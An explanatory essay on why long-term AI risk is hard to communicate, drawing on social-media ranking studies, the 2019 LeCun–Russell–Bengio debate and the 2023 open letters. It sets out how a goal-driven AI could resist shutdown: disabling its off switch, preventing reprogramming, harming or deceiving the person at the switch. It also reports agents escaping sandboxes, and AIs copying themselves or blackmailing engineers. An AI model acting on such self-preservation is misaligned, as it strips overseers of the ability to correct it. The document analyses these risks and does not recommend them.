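# Why AI alignment is hard to discuss in public, and how this affects public understanding of long-term risk

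## What makes long-term AI risk hard to talk about

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Some researchers who work on it believe failure could lead to human extinction or to a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Philosophers call such a danger an existential risk. For about two decades, people who believe this have tried to explain it to colleagues, journalists and strangers on the internet, who have often laughed or misunderstood them.

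A social media feed is a small, real example of a system that pursues the wrong goal. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared that ranking with a plain newest-first feed for 806 American users, and asked them about each post. Overall, the users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. The algorithm was designed to find posts that people would engage with, and engagement was a poor measure of which political posts they wanted to see.

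Finding a better goal is also hard. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts by users' political opponents and posts attacking users' own side.

The worry that AI could end the world is about a superintelligence with the same kind of mistake in it as a Twitter feed. A superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might understand that its makers wanted to correct it, and prevent them from doing so.

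People in the field have long called the dangers of future AI "long-term" risks, to distinguish them from the harms of systems already in use. The label made sense when dangerous systems looked far off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) considered what existential risks AI might bring "in the next century" and stated that the AI of its day posed none. It cited a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. Many people who still use the label now expect the danger within years, but a listener who hears "long-term" is likely to think of a problem for their grandchildren.

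### Why the argument is hard to make

Most of the dangers that frighten the public have already happened on a smaller scale. Covid made pandemics real to people, and Hiroshima did the same for nuclear war. AI has had accidents and scandals, but few people would recognise any of them as a small version of humanity losing control of AI.

AI's record may also keep looking good for a while. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why informed people disagree so sharply about artificial superintelligence (ASI), points out that societies usually let a technology spread and fix its problems as they appear, and that this mostly works. In the meantime, AI will bring new medicines and materials. People who warn of catastrophe are therefore, in Nielsen's words, "mostly going to keep seeming wrong", even if they turn out to be right. A sceptic can fairly answer that they will look the same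 if they are wrong. The forum post *Everything's normal until it's not*, from the early months of ChatGPT, predicts that people will get used to each new ability so quickly that no advance will feel like a warning.

Without an event to point to, advocates have to rely on an argument with several steps. They argue that companies will build systems more capable than people, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system's goals match those of its makers. Whatever the system's goal, staying switched on and gathering resources would help achieve it, a claim researchers call instrumental convergence. The system could therefore resist correction. Because it would be more capable than its overseers, it could succeed, and humanity would not get control back.

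A listener can reject the argument at any of these steps. Nielsen answers several common objections: nobody will build machines that seek power, people won't hand machines much power anyway, and we can always turn them off. He replies to the last by saying that society could not easily turn off Facebook or X either, because powerful interests have grown up around them. The objection takes five seconds to make and the reply takes some minutes, and then the listener has another objection. Even a patient listener who hears the whole argument and gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, would give the conclusion only about a one in three chance. That listener may feel that the argument could fail in five places, while the person making it considers a one in three chance an emergency.

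Nielsen thinks advocates have made this worse by focusing on whether a machine would go rogue. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever held it. For example, a doomsday cult could ask an obedient superintelligence to design a virus. People who find a rogue machine implausible tend to dismiss existential risk altogether, even though they have rejected only one route to it. He may be right, but presenting a second route also means the speaker has to make a second argument.

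People have no experience of long-term AI risk, so they draw on films to picture it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics with an interest in the future of AI in the summer of 2020 and asked them which stories about AI dominate. The most common example was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone thinking of the Terminator pictures armed robots that hate people and reasonably asks why a computer would hate anyone, but the alignment argument doesn't depend on hatred. HAL illustrates the argument much better. One of the scientists interviewed observed that HAL puts the outcome of the mission above the lives of the crew, and called this "an error of specification", meaning a fault in what someone told the machine to do.

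Almost all of these academics, however, thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and most did not think Hollywood was getting in the way of a sound argument. One called the idea that AI systems could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense". They spoke more than two years before ChatGPT, and they were guessing at what the public believes, since Chubb and colleagues did not survey the public. Still, some of them had thought about superintelligence and concluded that it was science fiction, although advocates often complain that people who say this have not thought about it.

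Most people would dismiss long-term AI risk out of habit. Someone who says that a software company might kill everyone sounds like a crank, and it is healthy to be suspicious of such claims. Nielsen concedes that ignoring wild-sounding scenarios is usually a good idea, and that many people group this one with the population bomb and the Y2K bug. His counterexample is the French aristocrats of the 1780s, who could not have conceived of the guillotine that was only a few years away. But that example is chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't help anyone tell beforehand which wild claims are right. Nielsen also mentions that people avoid thinking about the death of everyone because it is unpleasant.

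When a question is too technical for most people to judge, they ask what the experts think, but the experts disagree about long-term AI risk. Nielsen attributes this to differences in how much weight people place on simple models and rough analogies. He compares it with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists did not reach consensus until the 1980s and 1990s. Each side in the AI debate also attributes the other's position to self-interest, saying that the worried want publicity and grants or that the unworried want to get rich. Nielsen finds this too glib, since many of the worried have given up fortunes and the unworried also want to survive. He finds much of the writing on existential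 risk bombastic or overconfident, and he has met many sceptics who never tried to understand the best version of what they reject. These are impressions from conversation, but anyone who has followed the argument online will recognise both types.

Adding detail is the obvious way to fix a vague argument, but some details are dangerous to publish. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote that the most direct way to persuade someone that AI could cause extinction is to describe a concrete path to it. Making the path more concrete strengthens the case, but it also makes the description more like a set of instructions.

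His later talk recounts how Ted Taylor, the leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a nuclear weapon was so simple that he was unwilling to explain it. McPhee put Taylor's remarks in a book, and they prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own, so even a hint can be dangerous. But if people with a dangerous secret stay silent, they can sound to outsiders much like people with no argument.

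### Two early accounts of the difficulty

Critch and Krueger, both machine-learning researchers, listed several of these difficulties in their 2020 report. The report first sorts the ways AI could cause extinction, then identifies social risk factors that would make those outcomes more likely. One is a race between developers. Another is "discourse impairment", in which people and institutions fail to assess and address existential risk from AI because they have trouble communicating about it.

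Long-term AI risk could become harder to discuss in four ways. Advocates might raise so many unreasonable alarms that others stop listening. The topic might become tied to political ideologies. Researchers might stop sharing what they know because they fear the information could cause harm. Or the subject might remind people so much of exciting fiction that they take it less seriously than it deserves.

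Critch and Krueger had no measurements of any of this for AI. They wrote that politicisation could happen "someday", reasoning by analogy with climate change, where they noted that beliefs are closely tied to party membership. They also cited an argument that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Researchers can mislead the public by understating a risk or lose its trust by overstating one, like the boy who cried wolf, and it is hard for them to tell which mistake they are making. Critch and Krueger wanted a way to check whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, to each other and to the public, and whether public and expert opinion agree. They admitted that none of the 29 directions for technical research in their report would help with this, and suggested that social scientists take it up.

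*Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* is a September 2022 forum post by someone who had tried to explain AI alignment to others. It comes from the circles around effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per unit of effort and has funded much AI safety work. The post asks why AI safety was never on the news when journalists are comfortable talking about wars, pandemics and wildfires. Part of its answer is that when the subject came up, people thought either of lost jobs, as in the Industrial Revolution, or of robots setting cities on fire.

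The writer also found alignment hard to discuss with academics, and describes trying to discuss it with someone who finds Nick Bostrom's paperclip argument "too weird to be good analytic philosophy". In the argument, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Scholars of AI ethics were working on biased algorithms. The writer thought this work was important, but worried that it gave the impression that misalignment was only a matter of biased algorithms.

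The post closes with eight reasons why AI safety is so hard to talk about. Some concern the listener's discomfort, because the ideas upset ordinary intuitions about the pace of technology and people try to rationalise uncertainty away. Others concern the standing of science in general, such as a crisis in science journalism. Two of the eight are also ordinary grounds for doubting a claim. Little of the research had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and people in most cultures and eras have believed that their own time was the decisive one. The writer lists these as obstacles to communication, but an advocate who treats them only that way will do little to persuade a sceptic who sees them as reasons for doubt.

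The post also gives a reason for staying quiet that is unrelated to the audience's doubts. The writer reports a rough consensus within effective altruism that speaking bluntly in public would cause "social havoc", with markets crashing and people breaking laws because they thought nothing mattered any more. "Consensus" seems too strong, given that Bostrom had published a bestseller on superintelligence in 2014. One reader replied that havoc "isn't bad by default", since a publicity campaign might lead to regulation that stifled AI progress. Still, if people in the movement half believe that their message will cause panic, they will communicate it strangely.

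### What social media adds

Much of the public argument about AI takes place on social media, which suits it badly. A standard post on X is limited to 280 characters, about enough for one step of the argument or for the conclusion alone. People posting online also don't know who their audience is, as a speaker at a seminar does. The same post reaches a colleague who uses "alignment" as a technical term, a reporter looking for a quotation, and an illustrator who has just lost a client to an image generator. They will each interpret it differently, and they can reply in front of one another.

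Ranking posts by engagement adds a further difficulty, because it may favour hostile posts. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that users were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this effect was much stronger than that of emotional language. That could reflect whom people choose to follow. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues is better evidence about the ranking itself, because it compared the first ten posts in each user's engagement-based feed with the ten newest posts from accounts that user had chosen to follow. The posts were collected over two weeks in February 2023. The ranked posts expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users also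 said that the ranked political posts left them feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Of these users, 4,965 finished. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

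Two other experiments changed the mix of posts directly, and did shift feelings a little. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down or up in the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week, after three days of baseline measurement. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the other party rose by about 2.1 points when users saw fewer such posts and fell by about 2.5 when they saw more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, and found a real but tiny reduction of 0.03 standard deviations in an index of affective polarisation.

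The studies suggest that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts, at least on Twitter in 2023, but that the lasting effect on any one reader's feelings is small or nil. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. None of the experiments studied posts about AI. They studied hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and quarrels between AI researchers, who mostly do not sort themselves by party, may behave differently. Milli and colleagues raise the possibility that writers learn what the feed rewards and produce more of it, which matters more here than any shift in readers' feelings. A researcher who sees insults spread further than careful threads could learn this without feeling any worse about the other side.

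### Self-censorship, pluralistic ignorance and politicisation

A researcher may also decide to post nothing. Self-censorship means withholding a view because of the reaction one expects. A climate scientist censors herself if she believes the higher of two estimates but publishes the lower one to avoid looking like an alarmist. One person can self-censor alone, and she may be right about the reaction.

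Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people in a group privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. In a comment under the forum post *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a researcher recalls an AI lab at a large technology company where it was a faux pas to bring up the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), even over lunch. If seven of ten people at such a lunch were privately worried but kept quiet, each might take the others' silence as a sign that nobody else was worried. Their self-censorship would then have caused pluralistic ignorance. Self-censorship doesn't always have this effect. If the seven knew of one another's worry and kept quiet only because they feared their boss, they would not be mistaken about what the others thought.

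A factual question becomes politicised when people's views on it come to mark which political side they are on. In the United States, a person's opinion on whether humans are warming the planet is a fair guide to how they vote, although atmospheric physics is not itself political. This can happen even when people discuss the subject openly and often, and know each other's views.

Researchers need different methods to find out which of these problems affects the discussion of AI. An anonymous questionnaire can reveal views that people hide in public. To detect pluralistic ignorance, a researcher must also ask people to guess what their colleagues believe, and compare the guesses with the answers. Politicisation appears in opinion polls as a widening gap between parties. The remedies also differ. Publishing the questionnaire results might encourage the seven worried people at lunch to speak,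 because they would learn that they are the majority. It would do little for a scientist who fears her boss, and on a politicised question each side would probably question the survey's funding.

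## The 2019 Facebook argument over whether AI would resist being switched off

In September 2019, some of the best-known researchers in AI argued publicly about long-term risk in the comments on a Facebook post by Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook; and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Ben Pace copied the comments to LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

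Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of LeCun's employer, Facebook, had been arguing with Elon Musk about the dangers of AI for years. In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reported that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner that November, where LeCun and others tried and failed to change his mind. By July 2017 the two were arguing in public. Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a live video, and Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told a conference that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not people who worked on AI, a description that did not fit Russell, an AI researcher.

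### The article and the first objection

LeCun's post linked to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he and Zador had written for Scientific American. They argued that people connect intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence helped primates win status. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view AI would serve whatever goals people gave it. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a desire to dominate. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suspected that dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They were more worried about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

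This is a good answer to the fear that robots will hate us, but Zador and LeCun didn't discuss instrumental convergence, which gives a machine a reason to stay switched on whatever its goal. A commenter called Elliot Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money. He said he had never seen LeCun address this point.

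LeCun was familiar with the idea of misaligned values. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called HAL's killing of the astronauts in *2001* an example of "value misalignment". But in the Scientific American article, HAL turns on the crew "in an act of self-preservation", which makes HAL sound much more like the Terminator.

### Russell's coffee robot

Russell answered Olds's challenge with an example based on a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of choice that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button the robot can press to switch off the human. The best policy is to press the button,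 however small the chance that the human would switch the robot off. Russell had not given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

In a milder version of the argument, the robot can disable its own off switch. It receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, so a robot that maximises its expected reward will disable the switch. It would do the same if the chance of a shutdown were one in a thousand, because 1 is still more than 0.999.

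The calculation gives the same result if the machine's goal is stock-market profits or a cure for malaria instead of coffee, as long as the machine can't achieve that goal while switched off.

### LeCun's safeguards

Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of this, and LeCun gave five replies. First, once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself, so you can turn it off. Second, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. Third, they would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave themselves no way of adding new safeguards when it misbehaved. Fourth, even the cleverest machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as people are vulnerable to viruses. Fifth, a second machine designed only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat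 general ones.

The first reply is true but doesn't help with this robot, which could be shut down before it delivers the coffee. The second is much stronger. Without a penalty, disabling the switch gives the robot a reward of 1, and leaving it alone gives 0.8. If the designers subtract more than 0.2 from the reward for disabling the switch, the robot will leave it alone.

Russell was right that a robot with no safeguard would disable its off switch, though a simple safeguard would stop it, as LeCun argued. They disagreed about whether people would manage to put the right safeguards into a machine far more capable than this one. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, which would kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

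One difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty for disabling the switch. It has to exceed the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the job to the machine. If the chance is 20%, a job worth 1 needs a penalty above 0.2, and a job worth 1,000 needs one above 200. But a very large penalty can keep the robot from working at all. Suppose the job is worth 1, the penalty is 1,000, and the robot has a one in a thousand chance of disabling the switch by accident on its way to the kitchen. The expected penalty for setting out would be about 1 and the expected reward about 0.8, so the robot would never set out.

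A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as disabling the switch. A penalty for cutting the wire doesn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door or telling the person at the switch that all is well. Richard Mallah, another commenter, thought there were too many such caveats to write them all into an objective. He added that companies have strong financial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. This was the most direct answer to LeCun's point about brakes, and LeCun didn't reply to it specifically.

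LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, and asked why orangutans don't try to dominate if this is wrong. In Russell's model, an instrumental goal is exactly as strong as the reward at stake, which is 0.2 here. But real AI systems might not behave like the model's ideal agent, and the thread contained no evidence on whether they do.

### Zador's objection

Zador questioned whether killing the human was the best solution, since a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built for the purpose. Suppose that attacking the person in the example carries a 0.3 chance that somebody destroys the robot before it delivers the coffee. The robot then has a 0.7 chance of delivering the coffee if it attacks, so it does better to accept the 0.2 chance of being switched off. Zador's objection is sound for a weak robot, but a more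 capable robot might face a smaller risk of retaliation, and once that risk is below 0.2, attacking is again the better choice.

Zador wrote that an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives to killing people, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. He also suggested, rather rudely, that Zador was denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3.

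Zador replied with a different sum, asking for two numbers that add up to 4. The pair 642 and −638 works but isn't a natural answer, and he thought the killer robot was similarly unnatural. In his view, people think of it first because killing is one of the main solutions humans fall back on, though it isn't common in the rest of nature. He was applying his earlier point about evolved drives to the people who worry about AI. His argument does suggest that they may be too quick to imagine violence, but it doesn't help much with the forcefield, which is peaceful and would still leave people unable to correct the machine.

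### Facebook as the test case

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time". One of his examples was social media that selects content to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

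Russell and LeCun each thought that Facebook's example proved him right. Russell thought the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only the extremely stupid would do. LeCun called the story "unremarkable" because people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as they had when early jetliners lost their wings. He expected machines to be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio agreed that this was an advantage.

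LeCun had written that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered another counterexample by asking whether anyone had designed climate change. He argued that fossil-fuel companies were set up to make a profit and had outwitted everyone else while pursuing it.

LeCun then suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives".

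This was probably the best statement of the disagreement in the thread, and instrumental convergence could explain the "somehow". Suppose the robot's 0.2 risk is that someone will reprogram it to make tea. Once reprogrammed, it would not deliver the coffee, so its current objective gives it the same reason to prevent the reprogramming as to disable the switch. Bengio had come close to this point earlier, when he wrote that future AI might foil people's attempts to set its objectives. LeCun had replied that people could use equally powerful AI to set them. That would work only if the second AI did what its makers wanted, which was the original problem.

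### Bengio as facilitator

Bengio's most useful contribution was to summarise the arguments in order and let people correct him. Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun objected to the suggestion that his defensive machines would be like soldiers. He said they would be more like police, with jurisdiction only over other AI systems.

Bengio thought the argument depended on whether people could solve the problem of value misalignment. He thought it reasonable to expect that they would, but he wasn't sure. He guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. Nobody said whether this guess was right, though an answer would have shown what they disagreed about. If they all put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, they agreed about the technology and differed over how seriously to take a small risk to nearly eight billion people. If Russell's estimate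 was closer to 10%, they disagreed about the technology itself.

Bengio also worried that even if most developers were careful, one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system, which wouldn't have to be superintelligent. Companies already exploit the gap between what the law says and what is good for society, and the damage grows as they become more powerful. He agreed with LeCun that all this was quite different from the Terminator, and he didn't expect machines of that kind soon, but he thought it was not too early to start thinking about them.

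He also liked Russell's alternative to giving machines fixed objectives, which was to make them uncertain about what people want, so that they avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. Russell didn't apply this to the off switch in the thread, but doing so is easy. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.8 chance that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to its owner and a 0.2 chance that it will do harm worth −2, perhaps by scalding a child who has wandered into the hall, and that the owner will use the switch only in the second case. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8, because the owner prevents the harm. Disabling it is worth 0.8 minus 0.4, or 0.4. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone without needing a penalty for disabling it, although this result depends on its assumption that the owner knows best. Bengio described Russell's approach to LeCun, who didn't take it up.

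### What the thread achieved

On Facebook, a stranger asked a question and got a direct answer from a researcher who co-wrote the standard textbook, and experts corrected one another in public. LeCun's list of possible points of agreement and Zador's admission that value alignment "is not a solved problem" both came out of that exchange, and neither is in their article.

The conversation was hard to follow and often bad-tempered. At one point LeCun couldn't tell whether Russell was answering him or Zador. He and Russell also brought in an old quarrel. LeCun pasted a passage from Vanity Fair in which, he said, Russell had called him stupid. The word isn't in the passage, although Russell said that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun wrote that the problem could arise only in a fantasy world where the builders of superintelligence were "ridiculously stupid".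 Nobody defined a safeguard or wrote down a model that both sides would accept.

Alex Turner, who had spent that summer trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, thought this was a serious failing. More than a year later, when LessWrong's users were choosing the best posts of 2019, he argued in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* against including the thread. He called the debate "really, really confused" and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he noted that evolution giving animals a survival instinct does not show that things that did not evolve will lack one.

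According to Turner, they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy in a particular environment, given what we believe about the objective an AI might have, or how likely training is to produce a system that seeks power. In the coffee example, someone who thought the designers were equally likely to choose any penalty between 0 and 1 would put the chance of the robot disabling its switch at 20%. LeCun would presumably have answered that competent designers choose large penalties, and Russell that the robot would find something the penalty didn't cover. They would still have disagreed, but about something more definite than whether engineers are stupid. Turner admitted that his own formal work wasn't ready at the time, so blaming them for not using it is a little harsh.

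Others saw more value in the thread. Rob Bensinger, who nominated it, conceded that it might not stand well on its own. He thought it could help people who already knew about alignment understand why the field wasn't converging on safety, and help newcomers who wanted to know what the field's leaders believed. Turner accepted the first reason but feared that the thread would disorient newcomers. Another LessWrong user had learned from Pace's copy that unworried experts seemed to think alignment would be easy and that other controls could patch any gaps. The user also called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate".

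Turner was probably right that the argument changed no minds. But anyone who read to the end would have learned that both sides wanted safeguards and disagreed about how hard they would be to get right, which is much more than anyone could have learned from Musk and Zuckerberg.

Most people who heard about the thread probably did not read it to the end. Two weeks later, The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) introduced it as a debate about whether AI would "rise up and murder us all". The article explained instrumental convergence and quoted Russell's example and all five of LeCun's replies, but it left out Bengio, who had tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. It closed by asking how much to spend on a problem that, it said, many experts gave almost no chance of occurring. It cited no such estimates, and surveys of AI researchers have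 found more concern.

### The same argument in 2026

Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said it made him realise AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. In June 2023, he and LeCun took opposite sides in the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto. That October they argued on Facebook again. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* reported that the argument began when LeCun asked experts who did not believe in the extinction threat to speak up. He seems to have thought the sceptics were the ones keeping quiet.

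LeCun and Bengio disagreed again in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. LeCun posted a reply, which is reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). According to LeCun, Bengio had said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, like idealised scientists, because goals would give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed with "the whole premise" and didn't think a system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are "intrinsically unsafe", but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

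Bengio describes his plan in less extreme terms than LeCun does. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2026) that April, he said that present AI systems have "goals that we did not put in". He wanted to build a "Scientist AI" with no objective "besides being truthful". Truthfulness is an objective too, so LeCun's claim that useful systems need one is a weak objection to this plan. The harder question for Bengio is whether training can produce a system with only that objective.

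The coffee robot example shows how the two plans differ. A Scientist AI would get no reward for delivering coffee, so it would have no reason to protect the delivery. People could ask it whether another robot's plan was likely to disable the off switch. LeCun's machine would still have the goal of delivering the coffee, but its guardrails would be fixed limits, whereas the 2019 safeguard could be a penalty that a robot might accept in order to finish the delivery. In an interview with TIME, he proposed hard-wiring the guardrails so that the system cannot produce an output that breaks them. This removes the need to choose the size of the penalty, but someone still has to define what counts as disabling the switch.

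Bengio had moved the most. In 2019 he had asked LeCun to respond to Russell's argument, and now he was making it himself. Explaining on a World Economic Forum podcast why an AI might copy itself to other computers or blackmail an engineer, he said, "In order to achieve almost any mission you need to preserve yourself". By November 2026 CBS News had headlined an interview with him *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, which was about as blunt as anything Russell had written on Facebook. But he had moved towards LeCun in hoping that his Scientist AI could police harmful AI systems, much like the second machine in LeCun's fifth reply.

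LeCun's views had changed less. He told his interviewer in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that there was "no question" that machines would eventually match humans in every domain. But Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*, reported in Korean that LeCun again called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul that October, and said that AI was safer to develop than jet aircraft with proper safety standards. He also said that fine-tuning could keep language models from giving dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his calling them intrinsically unsafe in February.

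The technology had changed a great deal since 2019, when LeCun wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that, until somebody had the beginnings of a design, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents like this were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them.

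Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its designers asked. LeCun can fairly reply that the sandboxes were an ordinary engineering failure, like the wings that fell off early jetliners, and that engineers will learn to build better ones. But in 2019 he argued that nobody clever enough to build such machines would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards, and by 2026 he was complaining that a leading AI company's safeguards were bad.

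## The 2023 open letters and the charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio signed two public warnings about AI, a letter with a long list of demands and a single-sentence statement with no specific ones. Both reached far more people than the Facebook argument had. They also angered researchers who thought AI companies were already hurting people, and who might have seemed natural allies.

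### A long letter and a short one

The longer warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute. The signatories called on every AI lab to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to step in if the labs refused. Labs and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

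"Pause Giant AI Experiments" made its case by asking whether people should automate every job, let machines flood the news with propaganda, build minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. A reader could take the letter to be about misinformation, unemployment or human extinction, but most of the public debate that followed was about extinction.

By 29 March, the pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023), and it eventually had 31,810. Some early signatures were fake. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, pranksters signed as Yann LeCun and as Xi Jinping, China's president, and the institute then began verifying names. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed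 campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute had to explain in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. Few people at the leading labs signed, and none of those labs paused.

In the Center for AI Safety's shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, the signatories wrote that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, among more than 350 others. LeCun and Meta's leaders did not.

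Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the statement was kept to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about what could go wrong and what to do about it. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, told the New York Times that a list of 30 proposals "dilutes the message".

Hendrycks also wanted to correct a mistake about what other people believed. He told Roose that even people in AI thought there were only "a handful of doomers", when many more were worried in private. This is a claim of pluralistic ignorance, and a public list of names is a sensible remedy for it, because an engineer who had kept quiet could now point out that the chief executive had signed. In its preface, the center wrote of creating "common knowledge", meaning that worried people would know about one another and know that everyone else knew too.

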